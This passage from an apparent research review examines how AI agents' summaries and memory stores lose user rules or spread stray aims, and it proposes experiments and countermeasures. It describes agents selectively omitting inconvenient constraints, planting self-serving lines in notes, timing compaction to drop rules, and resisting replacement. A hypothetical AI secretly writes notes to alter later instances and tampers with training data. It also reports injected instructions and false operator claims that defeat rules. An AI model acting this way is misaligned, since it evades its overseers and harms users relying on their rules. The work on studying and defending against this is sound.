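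### Training summaries to preserve behavior

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a second goal: after compaction, the agent should behave as it would have with its full history. During training, the program lets the agent continue from the summary. It then computes how likely the same model would have been to write each next token if it could still see everything. The difference is the summary's distortion:

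*D* = Σ KL( *π*(· | summary) ‖ *π*(· | full history) )

Here *π* is the model's probability distribution over the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. The sum covers everything the agent writes until the next compaction. Training rewards task success and penalizes distortion.

In principle, this could protect a side constraint. Suppose an agent would delete an email with a probability of 1 percent given the full history, but 37 percent given a summary that omits the constraint. If we treat this as a single yes-or-no choice, the divergence is about 1.05. But if the agent has no chance to delete anything before the next compaction, omitting the constraint may add almost no divergence. A rule that matters once a month would therefore get little protection.

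The method also cannot distinguish good behavior from bad. If the agent pursues a stray aim when it has its full history, the most faithful summary will keep it pursuing that aim.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Compared with training on task success alone, the method raised accuracy from 58.2 to 62.8 percent on web research and from 46.8 to 51.1 percent on bug fixing. Adding only a penalty for distorted summaries lowered web-research accuracy to 56.7 percent. The gains came from also training the agent to act, after a summary, as it would with the full history.

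### Letting the agent choose the moment

Most programs compact the history when it reaches a set length, which can interrupt the agent halfway through a step. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCompact, which lets the agent help decide when to compact. At regular intervals, the program shows the model a short list of conditions. The model is supposed to compact when it has settled a subtask or is close to an answer, and to wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It must quote its own work exactly to support its decision.

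Across three sets of search questions, SelfCompact raised GLM-4.7-Flash's average accuracy to 46.4 percent, from 41.5 percent when the program compacted at a fixed length. When the model could compact at any time without the list, accuracy was 41.0 percent. The two other models tested also scored four to five points higher with SelfCompact than with fixed-length compaction.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but timing could also affect which rules survive. Constraints are more likely to survive in short histories and near the end of long ones. SelfCompact tends to compact earlier than a fixed threshold would, which could help a rule survive each summary, though frequent compaction would also give the agent more chances to lose it. An agent could in theory exploit this by compacting long after a rule it dislikes appears and right after a note it wants to keep. The program limits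 this somewhat by controlling when it asks the agent about compaction.

### Could an agent edit in its own favor?

An agent with an aim of its own could leave instructions that get in its way out of the summary and keep the notes that help. It could do the same with self-edited notes like MemGPT's. The agent wouldn't have to write anything false, so a reader who checked each sentence would find no errors. Salle and colleagues raise a milder version of this worry when they remark that a rule-breaking agent has little incentive to restate the rule.

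A simpler explanation fits the evidence so far: a summarizer that concentrates on finishing the task would lose rules without any motive to drop them. Rules disappear even when the summarizer has nothing to gain. In Chen's sessions, the request that conflicted with the rule came after compaction, so the summarizer couldn't have known which rule would be inconvenient. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into histories that mostly came from other models, and the compactors still dropped most of them. Cutting off old messages, which involves no model, loses even more.

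Salle and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with the idea that summaries lose rules mainly because agents leave out the ones they have already broken. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules, it usually did so before its first compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex never broke one that early, yet its summaries kept far fewer of the rules. This compares two different models, however, so it can't rule out that either one would drop more rules after breaking them.

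An agent with a stray aim also wouldn't necessarily summarize neutrally, and summaries are easy to steer. Chen planted instructions to the summarizer in a document that the agent read. A blunt instruction to omit the "deprecated" rules did not work on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which committed no violations. When the instruction was instead "to stay within the budget, drop policy notes", the model broke the policy in 65 percent of sessions, compared with 40 percent when the document contained no instruction. An agent could write such a line in its own notes, where it might look like ordinary housekeeping.

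### An experiment to separate the explanations

Chen's experiment varied who wrote the summary, but a full test would also need to vary whether the agent had already broken a rule.

Researchers could start with a history in which the user has banned internet access. They would make two versions of equal length. In one, the agent downloads a file, and in the other it reads a similar file that it already has. The same model would then summarize both versions, sometimes believing that the work was its own and sometimes believing that it was another agent's. If *k* is the share of summaries that keep the ban, the self-serving effect is

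(*k*own, clean − *k*own, broken) − (*k*other, clean − *k*other, broken).

If models merely focus on the task, the effect should be close to zero, since only the history's stated author changes. Suppose instead that a model keeps the ban in half of its summaries of clean histories, whoever the stated author is. When the history contains a violation, it keeps the ban in 30 percent of summaries if the history is presented as its own and 45 percent if it is presented as the other agent's. The effect would then be 15 percentage points, and researchers would need about 350 summaries in each of the four groups to detect it reliably.

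It would be useful to also track a second rule that the agent hasn't broken. If that rule also disappears more often after a violation, the violation may simply have taken up space in the summary. The hardest part might be getting a model to treat its own work as someone else's.

In a related test, researchers could train one copy of a model to have a harmless hidden aim, then have it and an ordinary copy summarize the same histories. If the trained copy kept notes about that aim more often, that would be direct evidence that an agent's aims can influence what it keeps.

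### Pinning rules outside the summary

Developers can protect rules without first settling the question of motive. Chen proposes constraint pinning, in which the program keeps each rule in a separate block, adds it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. In the main test, this eliminated violations after compaction and used about 47 tokens. Pinning still worked when the program pinned the relevant rule along with 15 irrelevant ones.

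Agents with a pinned rule completed 99 percent of permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when they could see the rule in their full history, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. A prompt warning the agents not to trust outside content didn't restore missing rules, and violations stayed at 43 percent.

Pinned rules are still vulnerable to false claims of authority. When a recent message was falsely presented as an operator's update replacing the pinned rules, agents broke those rules in 17 percent of sessions. Labeling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced this only to 10 percent. Chen argues that a real fix requires a channel for operators outside the text the model reads. Operators also need this channel to make legitimate changes, such as unpinning the rare-books rule once the curator has finished.

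Pinning also requires a rule that the program can identify and quote, so a restriction that a user only implied would still depend on the summary.

### Extracting constraints from what users say

Wang and colleagues use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any side constraint into a list, which the program adds after the summary. In the table, "followed" is the share of two-choice questions on which a model picked the answer that satisfied the constraint.

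| History | Kept in summary | Kept in list | Followed with summary alone | Followed with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agents | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Ordinary chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

This takes the decision away from the working agent. Because the small model reads only user messages, a target the agent invented can't enter the list unless a user repeats it. But the list would also miss restrictions that reached the agent through a file or a tool, and a list that only grows would keep rules the user has since withdrawn.

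Two-choice questions are also easier than real work. In the simulated inbox, some agents deleted emails without permission even immediately after the user repeated the instruction. A program that requires confirmation before each deletion would be a stronger safeguard than any wording in the context.

### Compacting by type

Zerhoudi and colleagues sort the whole memory instead of only the user's messages. A classifier labels each item as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or past event. The program keeps constraints and procedures in full, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces events to placeholders. It then checks that every constraint is still there. Across five public collections of text, this method kept two to four times as many safety rules as the best single-prompt summarizer and still had 96 percent of them after five rounds.

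If the constraints and procedures alone don't fit, the program reports that compaction is unsafe instead of dropping some of them.

Everything depends on the classifier. By default, GPT-5.4 mini estimates how much more likely an unsafe action would become if an item were missing:

margin(*i*) = max over actions *a* of [ P(unsafe | *a*, without *i*) − P(unsafe | *a*, with *i*) ]

Items that score above 0.5 count as constraints. This catches facts that don't look like rules, such as a penicillin allergy. But the librarian's restriction might score low, since editing a rare-book record too early isn't obviously unsafe. The program could then treat the restriction as a preference and compress it.

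The opposite mistake would help a stray aim persist. If the catalogue agent wrote "Never let the nightly report exceed fifty errors", a classifier might mistake it for a constraint, and the program would then preserve it word for word. Zerhoudi and colleagues partly guard against this by weighting each item by its source: 1.5 for system instructions, 1.0 for users and 0.6 for retrieved text. The agent's note would probably count as retrieved text, so the classifier would have to be much more confident that it was a constraint than if the librarian had written the same sentence.

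## Does human memory favour a person's current goals?

People also remember only part of what happens to them, and psychologists have studied for about a century whether goals influence which part. Goals seem to make some memories easier to recall, but the most famous evidence for this has turned out to be unreliable. Researchers can use these findings to design experiments on agents and to identify features of human memory that an agent's memory store lacks, but the findings are not evidence about language models.

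### The self-memory system

*The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* (Conway and Pleydell-Pearce, 2000) presents an influential theory that a memory of one's own life is a temporary construction, which the mind assembles from stored knowledge under the influence of current goals.

The theory calls those goals, and the processes that manage them, the working self. The goals form a hierarchy, so someone who wants a degree might have the subgoals of passing a course and arriving at the exam on time. *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004) presents a later version of the theory, in which each goal contains a standard, a way to measure how far the world is from it, and plans for changing that distance. People experience their progress as emotion.

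The stored knowledge, called the autobiographical knowledge base, has layers. The top layer is a person's understanding of their life as a whole, followed by lifetime periods and then general events. *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self* gives "my time at the University of Leuven" as an example of a lifetime period and driving to class in the mornings as an example of a general event. A separate system holds episodic memories, the sights, sounds and feelings of particular moments. A deliberate search usually starts with general events and works toward the details. A cue can also activate an episodic memory directly if the two match closely, much as the encoding specificity principle holds.

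Conway and colleagues think memory has to meet two conflicting demands. The first, correspondence, is to keep an accurate record of recent activity. Without one, someone who had locked the front door would keep going back to lock it. The second, coherence, is to keep a stable account of who one is. To do this, the working self makes memories that support the current self-image easier to recall, and it may distort or inhibit memories that undermine that image.

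Correspondence matters most in the short term. Most episodic memories disappear quickly, many possibly during the next night's sleep. The few that last do so because they are relevant to a goal. The mind then slowly connects them to the more general layers, where they mainly serve coherence.

The theory is hard to test as a whole because its two demands allow it to explain both accurate and flattering memories. Experiments on narrower claims are more informative.

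### Recall that fits a desired self-image

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory for support, but can believe only what they manage to justify. Some of her evidence comes from experiments she ran with Sanitioso and Fong, published the same year. They led some students to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion, then had them list memories of their own behavior. Students in the introversion group were more likely to list an introverted memory first, and they listed more of them. In another experiment, students in the introversion group recalled introverted memories faster and extraverted ones more slowly.

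The students couldn't believe whatever they wanted about themselves. In a related experiment, extraverts who had learned that introversion was beneficial still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda takes this as a sign that the students searched selectively through real memories.

A later test shows the size of the effect more clearly. In *Implicit and explicit Motivated Self-Perception as hypothesis-driven self-construal*, Kaufmann, Sojo and colleagues had 127 psychology students read about a fictional study that linked either introversion or extraversion to success at work. The students then listed memories that showed how shy or outgoing they were. Introverted memories made up 39.5 percent of the list in the group that read about introversion and 24.2 percent in the group that read about extraversion, a difference of about half a standard deviation.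 Self-ratings differed in the same direction, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which of the two messages changed what students remembered. The students also rated themselves before listing any memories, which may have steered them toward memories that matched their ratings.

A simpler explanation is that reading about introversion brings introverted moments to mind, whatever the reader wants. One control from the 1990 work counts against this. Kaufmann and colleagues report that students, few of whom wanted to join the police, read that a trait helps police officers and agreed that it was desirable, but didn't rate themselves any higher on it. However, this control measured self-ratings rather than memories.

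Some apparent recall may involve little searching of memory. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who had come to believe that toothbrushing was bad for their health reported having brushed less often recently than people who believed it was good for them. She points out that they could have inferred their past behaviour from their new attitude.

### Remembering one thing can suppress another

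In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994) had 36 students study six words from each of eight categories, in category-word pairs such as "Fruit Orange". The students then practiced recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, with the first two letters as a hint. After 20 minutes of unrelated work, they took a surprise test on all the words.

| Words | Recalled |
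|---|---|
| Practiced | 73.6% |
| Unpracticed, from a practiced category | 37.5% |
| From a category with no practice | 48.4% |

Practice helped the practiced words and hurt their neighbors. This is retrieval-induced forgetting. A simple model explains it as competition, where the chance of recalling a word is its share of the total strength in its category:

P(orange | fruit) = strength of orange / sum of strengths of all the fruits

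If six fruits start with equal strength and practice doubles the strength of three, the chance of drawing each of the other three on a single attempt falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 9.

But the results don't fit the model. If practice strengthens common and rare examples by the same proportion, recall of unpracticed examples in the same categories should also fall by the same proportion. Instead, recall fell by 28.0 percent for common examples, such as orange, and by 15.4 percent for rare ones, such as hickory in the category of trees. In later experiments, recall of rare examples fell little even when they had strong, practiced competitors. Anderson and colleagues conclude that retrieval probably suppresses competing memories. Common examples would then be suppressed most because they are the most likely to come to mind when a person is trying to recall something else.

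According to Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012), the effect can last as long as a week, but it disappears if people occasionally see the unpracticed items again during practice.

The experimenters chose which words the students practiced, so the students' own goals didn't affect the choice. Retrieval-induced forgetting would favor a person's current goals only if people retrieve goal-related memories more often than other memories. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

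### Intentions stay ready, at least until they are done

*Representation of Intentions* (Goschke and Kuhl, 1993) provides more direct evidence. In four experiments, people memorized two short texts describing simple activities, then learned that they would later have to carry out the activities in one of them. On a recognition test taken before they did so, they recognized words from that text faster than words from the other.

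Deliberate rehearsal doesn't seem to explain this advantage. It remained when the procedure prevented rehearsal, and when people expected a recall test on both texts. It was absent when they expected only to watch someone else perform the activity. Goschke and Kuhl conclude that the mind keeps an intention slightly active below the level of awareness. *The representation of delayed intentions* (Freeman and Ellis, 2003) explores whether the advantage comes from preparing a physical action rather than from the special status of intentions. If so, the effect might not extend to goals that involve no particular movement.

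Several early studies found that the advantage ends once the person has acted. Meilan, in *Activation and Deactivation Processes in the Postponed Intention Paradigm*, repeated the procedure and found the advantage before people acted but not afterward. Marsh, Hicks and Bryan (1999), in *The activation of unrelated and canceled intentions*, describe a stronger result, in which a fulfilled intention becomes less accessible than neutral material.

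The release is often incomplete, though. Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020), in *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, reviewed twenty years of research and found that in most of the more recent studies, people kept retrieving intentions they had completed. Someone might take the same medication twice, for example. In *The failure of deactivating intentions* (2012), people responded more slowly to old cues than to equally unusual items that had never been cues. This slowing weakened over time.

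The disagreement comes partly from the methods. The early studies mostly measured how quickly people responded to words describing the finished action, while many later ones showed people the old cue again. A finished intention could easily become less active in memory and still come back to mind when the person sees its cue. Möschl and colleagues also argue that the two accounts may be compatible, and that the outcome depends on factors such as how noticeable the cue is and how strongly the person links it to the action.

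### The Zeigarnik effect

Popular accounts of goals and memory usually cite Bluma Zeigarnik, who reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. She had 32 participants work on about twenty small tasks and stopped them partway through some. By her measure, they later recalled 1.9 times as many interrupted tasks as completed ones.

Ghibellini and Meier (2025) show in *Interruption, recall and resumption* that this measure exaggerates the effect. If one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, their ratio is 2. If another recalls four interrupted and eight completed, their ratio is 0.5. Together they recall twelve of each, but the average of their ratios is 1.25. Averaging the numbers of tasks before calculating the ratio avoids the problem and lowers Zeigarnik's figure to 1.61.

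Ghibellini and Meier combined 38 publications in this way and got a ratio of 0.99, which means no advantage for interrupted tasks. Eight publications with more detailed data, Zeigarnik's among them, gave a small positive effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

Ghibellini and Meier suggest that Zeigarnik's participants were unusually absorbed in their tasks, partly because people in the 1920s had more respect for professors. Their own figures don't fit this very well. Across the studies, the ratio was 0.88 when experimenters created pressure to perform and 1.07 when they kept the atmosphere relaxed. Personality might explain the difference, but Ghibellini and Meier could examine pressure and achievement motivation together in only one of the studies.

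There is better evidence that people tend to go back to interrupted tasks when they get the chance, a related effect that Maria Ovsiankina reported in 1928. Across 21 publications, they did so about 67 percent of the time. Ghibellini and Meier compare this with a chance rate of 50 percent, which is questionable because nobody knows how often people left alone with an unfinished puzzle would pick it up anyway. Ghibellini and Meier treat the 67 percent as only indicative.

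In one of these studies, some patients with severe amnesia resumed a puzzle they couldn't remember starting, though perhaps out of boredom. An unfinished task can apparently influence what people do without being easier to recall. That would also explain why people can recognize intentions more quickly even when the Zeigarnik effect doesn't appear.

### How an agent's memory differs

| Feature | Human memory | AI agent with a text store |
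|---|---|---|
| Goal-dependent filter | Goals affect how easily some memories come to mind | Prompts, scoring rules and the summarizer decide what passes |
| Reconstruction at recall | The mind rebuilds a memory each time | Retrieval copies the stored words, and rewriting happens in summaries and reflections |
| Exact stored text | Details fade quickly | A note can stay identical for years |
| Deletion | Forgetting can be a temporary loss of access | A program can erase one note completely |
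| Outside inspection | Others see only what a person says and does | Developers can read the notes, unless the store is encrypted or not made of text |
| Sleep | It may affect which memories outlast the day | Consolidation runs whenever the program schedules it |
| Emotion | It may register progress toward a goal | A numerical rating is the nearest equivalent |

Human memory and agent memory look most alike in how they filter information, but a person's goals and memory belong to the same mind. An agent's summary can come from a different model that does not share the agent's aims, as in Chen's experiment with three summarizers.

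A person's memory of last winter can shift as their goals change. The catalogue agent's note "keep nightly report under fifty" will have the same wording in December as in January, so any reconstruction happens when the model reads the note, since it may interpret the same words differently.

For aims that should end, the most important difference between human memory and an agent's notes is probably the effect of completion. When people finish something, the intention usually comes to mind at least somewhat less easily. Finishing a task doesn't change a text note, so the target for the nightly report stays just as easy to find after the move to the new database is over. A rule that expires notes after a period without use would keep a finished aim that the agent kept reading, so the agent or the program has to mark the aim as done.

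Deletion can also be more permanent than human forgetting. A reminder may bring back something a person seemed to have lost, but it can't recover the librarian's rule about rare books once a program has erased that rule.

In Conway and colleagues' theory, emotions signal how well a person is progressing toward a goal. Someone pursuing a pointless goal might become frustrated and reconsider it. A memory store has no such signal unless a designer adds one, such as a score for how often a memory has helped.

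### Turning the analogy into experiments

Motivated recall would be fairly easy to test on an agent. Researchers could fill a memory store with twenty records of the agent working carefully and twenty of it working quickly. They would tell the agent in some runs that careful agents do best at its job, in others that quick agents do, and in the rest they would tell it neither. The agent would then search its records and describe how it usually works. The runs without either message would provide the baseline that Kaufmann and colleagues lacked.

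The word "careful" in the prompt could pull up records about careful work simply because embedding search responds to wording. To test this, a fourth group could read that carefulness helps in some unrelated job, like the students who read about police officers. If the agent favored records of careful work only when the trait mattered for its own role, wording would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also separate the steps of recall more clearly in an agent than psychologists can in a person. The program can log every search, which would show whether the bias entered when the agent wrote its queries, chose which records to open, or described them.

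Another experiment would test whether agents repeat finished tasks. The catalogue agent could be told to email the curator when a batch of rare books is ready. After it had sent the email, a later session would repeat the cue, with a note that either did or didn't record that the email had been sent. In people, interference from a finished intention weakens with time. For an agent, waiting should make no difference unless the program uses the note's age or the model infers something from a date in the text.

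The analogy gives the wrong pattern for retrieval-induced forgetting. If a program ranks notes by similarity alone, retrieving one note doesn't change the scores of the others. If it adds a bonus for past use, some unused notes will drop below the cut-off, starting with the weakest matches because they were already closest to it. In the students, recall fell most for the strongest competitors.

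## Can stored memories evolve as a population?

A memory store holds many notes, which the agent keeps copying, merging and rewriting. The store's overall contents can therefore change over months, even if nobody plans it. If notes recording ambitious aims tended to leave more copies than notes recording modest ones, they would make up a growing share of the store, much as a trait spreads through a population of animals.

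The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for this kind of evolution, and researchers also apply them to human culture. According to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, a paper on human cooperation, individuals must differ in their traits, offspring must resemble their parents, and individuals with different traits must leave different numbers of offspring.

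Notes easily meet the first condition. They meet the second whenever an agent bases a new note on an old one, as the memory systems in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* did after each retrieval. A note that stays in the store also meets it, as a perfect copy of itself. Notes meet the third if ratings, retrieval rules or summaries keep some kinds of notes more often than others, as many do. It is less clear whether these differences favor stray aims, or whether rewriting preserves an aim well enough for the differences to accumulate.

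### The Price equation with four notes

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. One comes from selection, which makes some existing types more common than others. The other comes from changes that happen during copying, which biologists call transmission:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is a note's ambition. It is 0 if the note's aim stays within the assigned task and 1 if its aim is lasting influence over everything the agent can reach. The number of copies a note leaves after one round of rewriting is *w*, the average of *w* is *w̄*, and Δ*z* is the change in ambition from a note to its copy. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if more ambitious notes tend to leave more copies, and E is an average over all the notes.

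Suppose the catalogue agent rewrites a store of four notes, and each rewrite makes the aim slightly bolder:

| Note | Ambition | Copies | Ambition of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date formats in this batch | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Merge duplicates before the move | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Keep nightly report under fifty | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Argue for keeping the agent | 0.8 | 2 | 0.85 |

The average ambition starts at 0.40. If the copies were exact, the new store would hold notes with ambitions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.55, so the covariance term is 0.15. Rewriting adds 0.05 to each copy, so the second term is 0.05 and the new average is 0.60.

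With exact copying, selection could never push the average above 0.8, because it only changes how common the existing notes are. Once every note in the store was a copy of the most ambitious one, the covariance would be zero and selection would stop. Rewriting can raise the average past this limit because it can produce a note more ambitious than any before it.

The equation holds for any store, whatever caused the change, so a positive covariance doesn't prove that ambition helped the notes spread. If the program had filled the four places by picking notes at random, the average would still have risen by 0.15 or more about 17 percent of the time. In a store of 400 notes with the same mix, a rise that large would almost never happen by chance. *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance amounts to selection, and that the equation doesn't imply that either part is larger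 than the other.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, suggests that when a human tradition looks well designed, biases in how people pass it on may explain this better than competition between traditions does.

### Convergence on the learner's prior

Some of the best theory about changes during copying comes from research on language. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a chain of learners. The first hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the second, who does the same for the third. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule using the sentences it hears, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

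Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of finding a given language far along the chain approaches the learners' prior probability for it. The starting language stops mattering, and so does the amount each learner hears, which affects only how long this takes. The core of the proof is short. Write *P*(*i*) for the prior probability of language *i* and *d* for the sentences a learner hears. If the previous speaker's language *j* already follows the prior, the next learner picks language *i* with probability

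Σ*d* *P*(*i* | *d*) Σ*j* *P*(*d* | *j*) *P*(*j*) = Σ*d* *P*(*i* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*i*)

The prior therefore reproduces itself at every step, and under fairly mild conditions a chain that starts anywhere else ends up there too.

With only two languages, the long-run share of the first is *q*₁₂ / (*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁), where *q*₁₂ is the chance that a learner who hears the second picks up the first, and *q*₂₁ is the chance of the reverse. The same formula applies to an agent's notes. Suppose each rewrite turns a broad aim into a narrow one 30 percent of the time and a narrow aim into a broad one 10 percent of the time. The long-run share of broad aims is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. After five rewrites, broad aims would make up about 31 percent of a store that began with only broad aims, and about 23 percent of one that began with none. These changes don't involve selection, because every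 note leaves the same number of copies.

If this describes agents well, the aims in an old memory store mostly reflect the model that keeps rewriting it. Aims that don't fit the model's tendencies would fade, and aims that do fit would keep appearing, even in a store that began without them.

Three features of real agents limit how far the result applies to them. First, an agent can copy a note word for word, in which case neither aim ever turns into the other. Griffiths and Kalish call such states sinks, and a chain with more than one sink can stay wherever it started. Second, the model may write the most likely version of a note instead of choosing at random. For learners who always pick the most probable language, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information is passed along. Third, an agent rewriting its store usually reads many notes at once, whereas each learner in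 the basic model learns from only one predecessor.

Even a weak bias can add up over many steps. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each adult learned a small artificial language from the previous participant. Unpredictable variation in the language gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

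### Cultural attraction

The social scientist Dan Sperber proposed a related idea about human culture. People seldom copy a story or custom exactly. They reconstruct it, and if their reconstructions tend to err in the same direction, different versions drift toward the same form, called an attractor.

Attraction can cancel the effect of selection. Suppose that, in the four-note example, each rewrite moves an aim halfway toward an ambition of 0.2 because the model tends to describe its aims modestly. The covariance term is still 0.15, since the most ambitious note still leaves the most copies. But the copies now have ambitions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, so rewriting subtracts 0.175 and the store's average ambition falls from 0.40 to 0.375.

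Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, distinguish three nested kinds of model, which they call evolutionary, selectional and replicative. The evolutionary kind is the broadest and requires only a population of items whose frequencies change over time. Almost any memory store evolves in that sense. Claidière and colleagues argue that most research has used selectional models and has left out how people reconstruct what they pass on.

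*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that attractors can come from the surroundings as well as from the mind of whoever does the copying. For the catalogue agent, these surroundings could include a word limit on summaries, a prompt for next steps, or a report that turns red every few nights. The paper also notes that Claidière and colleagues now define attraction in a way that covers every case of cultural change. That makes the general theory hard to test against selection, though a claim about a particular attractor is easy to test.

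### Long chains of language models

Psychologists test such claims with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of these experiments, reports that human chains favor negative over positive information, social over nonsocial information, and details that fit stereotypes over those that don't.

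In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran the same kind of chain with ChatGPT, counted which details of the original survived, and found many of the same biases. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also considered newly invented details and found that a story's overall emotion stayed stable. Both results could be true if retellers keep the negative details and invent others that balance them.

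Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They started from 20 texts by people and passed each one along for 50 steps, with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became, and fitted a line for each property:

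final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at *I* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues take as the attractor's position. For example, the rule that moved ambition halfway toward 0.2 has *I* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, so its chains settle at 0.2. The smaller *s* is, the less the starting text matters and the stronger the attractor.

Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. Instructions to continue a text had the strongest effect, and instructions to rephrase it had the weakest. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractor and fell quickly to nearly zero. If this carries over to agents, a prompt to reflect on notes should pull them toward the model's defaults faster than a prompt to shorten them faithfully, because reflection leaves the model more freedom.

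The result of a single step poorly predicted the result of the whole chain. When the models were told to take inspiration from the text, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A fitted line will have a slope below 1 whenever the final text only partly reflects the original, even if the texts end up scattered. With the Llama models, positivity split into two peaks, which a single attractor can't describe. Perez and colleagues also chose not to interpret their attractors as priors, because language models may not have priors the way people do.

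In the more recent *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash pass a text along for 100 steps, each time with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran every chain 100 times. They tracked 26 facts and phrases in a 195-word news story about library renovations, and on average 8.8 were left at the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text hardly changed. The city's name survived in every run, while half of the hedges were gone after one step.

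The same study measured how assertive a text was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, ranging from 2.4 to 7.2, all ended near 4.4:

| Starting version | Change in assertiveness over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The two most hedged | +1.7 on average |
| The three most assertive | −2.3 on average |

So the model made bold claims more cautious and tentative ones firmer. A stray aim that began as "I must protect the nightly report at any cost" might sound fairly mild by the end of such a chain.

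Ghafouri and Ferrara's third test, which was less reassuring, started with a text that neutrally described three views about personal data. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and wording such as "ensure" and "prioritize" had grown from 1.1 to 3.1 percent of the text. The texts still took little position on the issue, but a neutral note that gains such words starts to read like an instruction, and an agent may follow it.

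### From chains to a shared store

In all these chains, each text had exactly one successor. Every *w* was therefore 1, so the covariance was zero and any change in a whole text came from transmission. The chains show where a model's rewriting leads, but they can't show whether some notes would outcompete others.

The facts within each text competed, since each one either survived a step or didn't. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that when a text presented several political arguments, strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared. If a memory store merged all its notes into one summary, the aims in that summary might compete similarly.

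Selection between whole notes becomes more important when several agents use the same memory store. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several Claude Code agents working on one task and sharing a CLAUDE.md file. If one agent saves a conclusion about its goals, the others can read it in their next session. According to the post, agents that learn on the job will probably share memory more widely, because passing everything through conversation would be inefficient.

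*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* and *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* each cover part of this process, but neither tracks many competing aims through repeated rounds of copying.

A note's wording may give it an advantage, however ambitious the aim it expresses. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, such as products, described by either a person or a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the model-written description more often than people did. If the same preference affects which notes an agent keeps, notes in the agent's own words would have an edge over notes in the librarian's. That edge would extend to any aim the agent had expressed, or rule it had restated, in its own words.

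Researchers could measure both parts of the Price equation in a real memory store. The program would log which earlier note each new note came from, and raters would score each note's ambition without knowing how many copies it had left. A second store, in which the program chose at random which notes to keep, would show how much of the covariance was due to chance. Developers should change the summary prompt if the covariance is near zero and rewriting steadily raises ambition, but look at the ratings and retrieval rules if the covariance is large.

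### Aims that promote their own copying

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025), Alex Mallen gives a reason to expect a positive covariance. A meme is an idea or habit that spreads by copying. Memetic spread here means that an initially rare disposition becomes more common or more potent through long-term memory.

In this argument, an agent that comes to want lasting influence, for whatever reason, has a motive to make later sessions share its values, because they can then continue its work. If it can write to memory, it also has a way to do so. An agent that only wants to finish today's batch has no such motive and little use for writing to memory. Values that include a desire for long-term influence are therefore more likely to spread, and Mallen argues that many such values are dangerous.

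In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does something small about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory store that people can't read, so that later instances will care more. Over time, the concern could grow into a value strong enough that the AI secretly tampers with the training data for future models.

The note "Argue for keeping the agent" is the closest case for the catalogue agent. Anyone who takes that aim seriously has a reason to tell next year's sessions about it. The aim of keeping dates in a consistent format gives no reason to write more notes about date formats than the work needs.

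Ordinary testing before release could easily miss this. A developer can fill a test store with as many notes as a real one, but Mallen points out that it may be impossible to simulate the long chain of causes behind a real store. Each note in a year-old store exists partly because of earlier notes and has survived many rounds of selection. Invented notes haven't gone through that selection, so they could have the right length and subject matter and still lack the aims that survive it.

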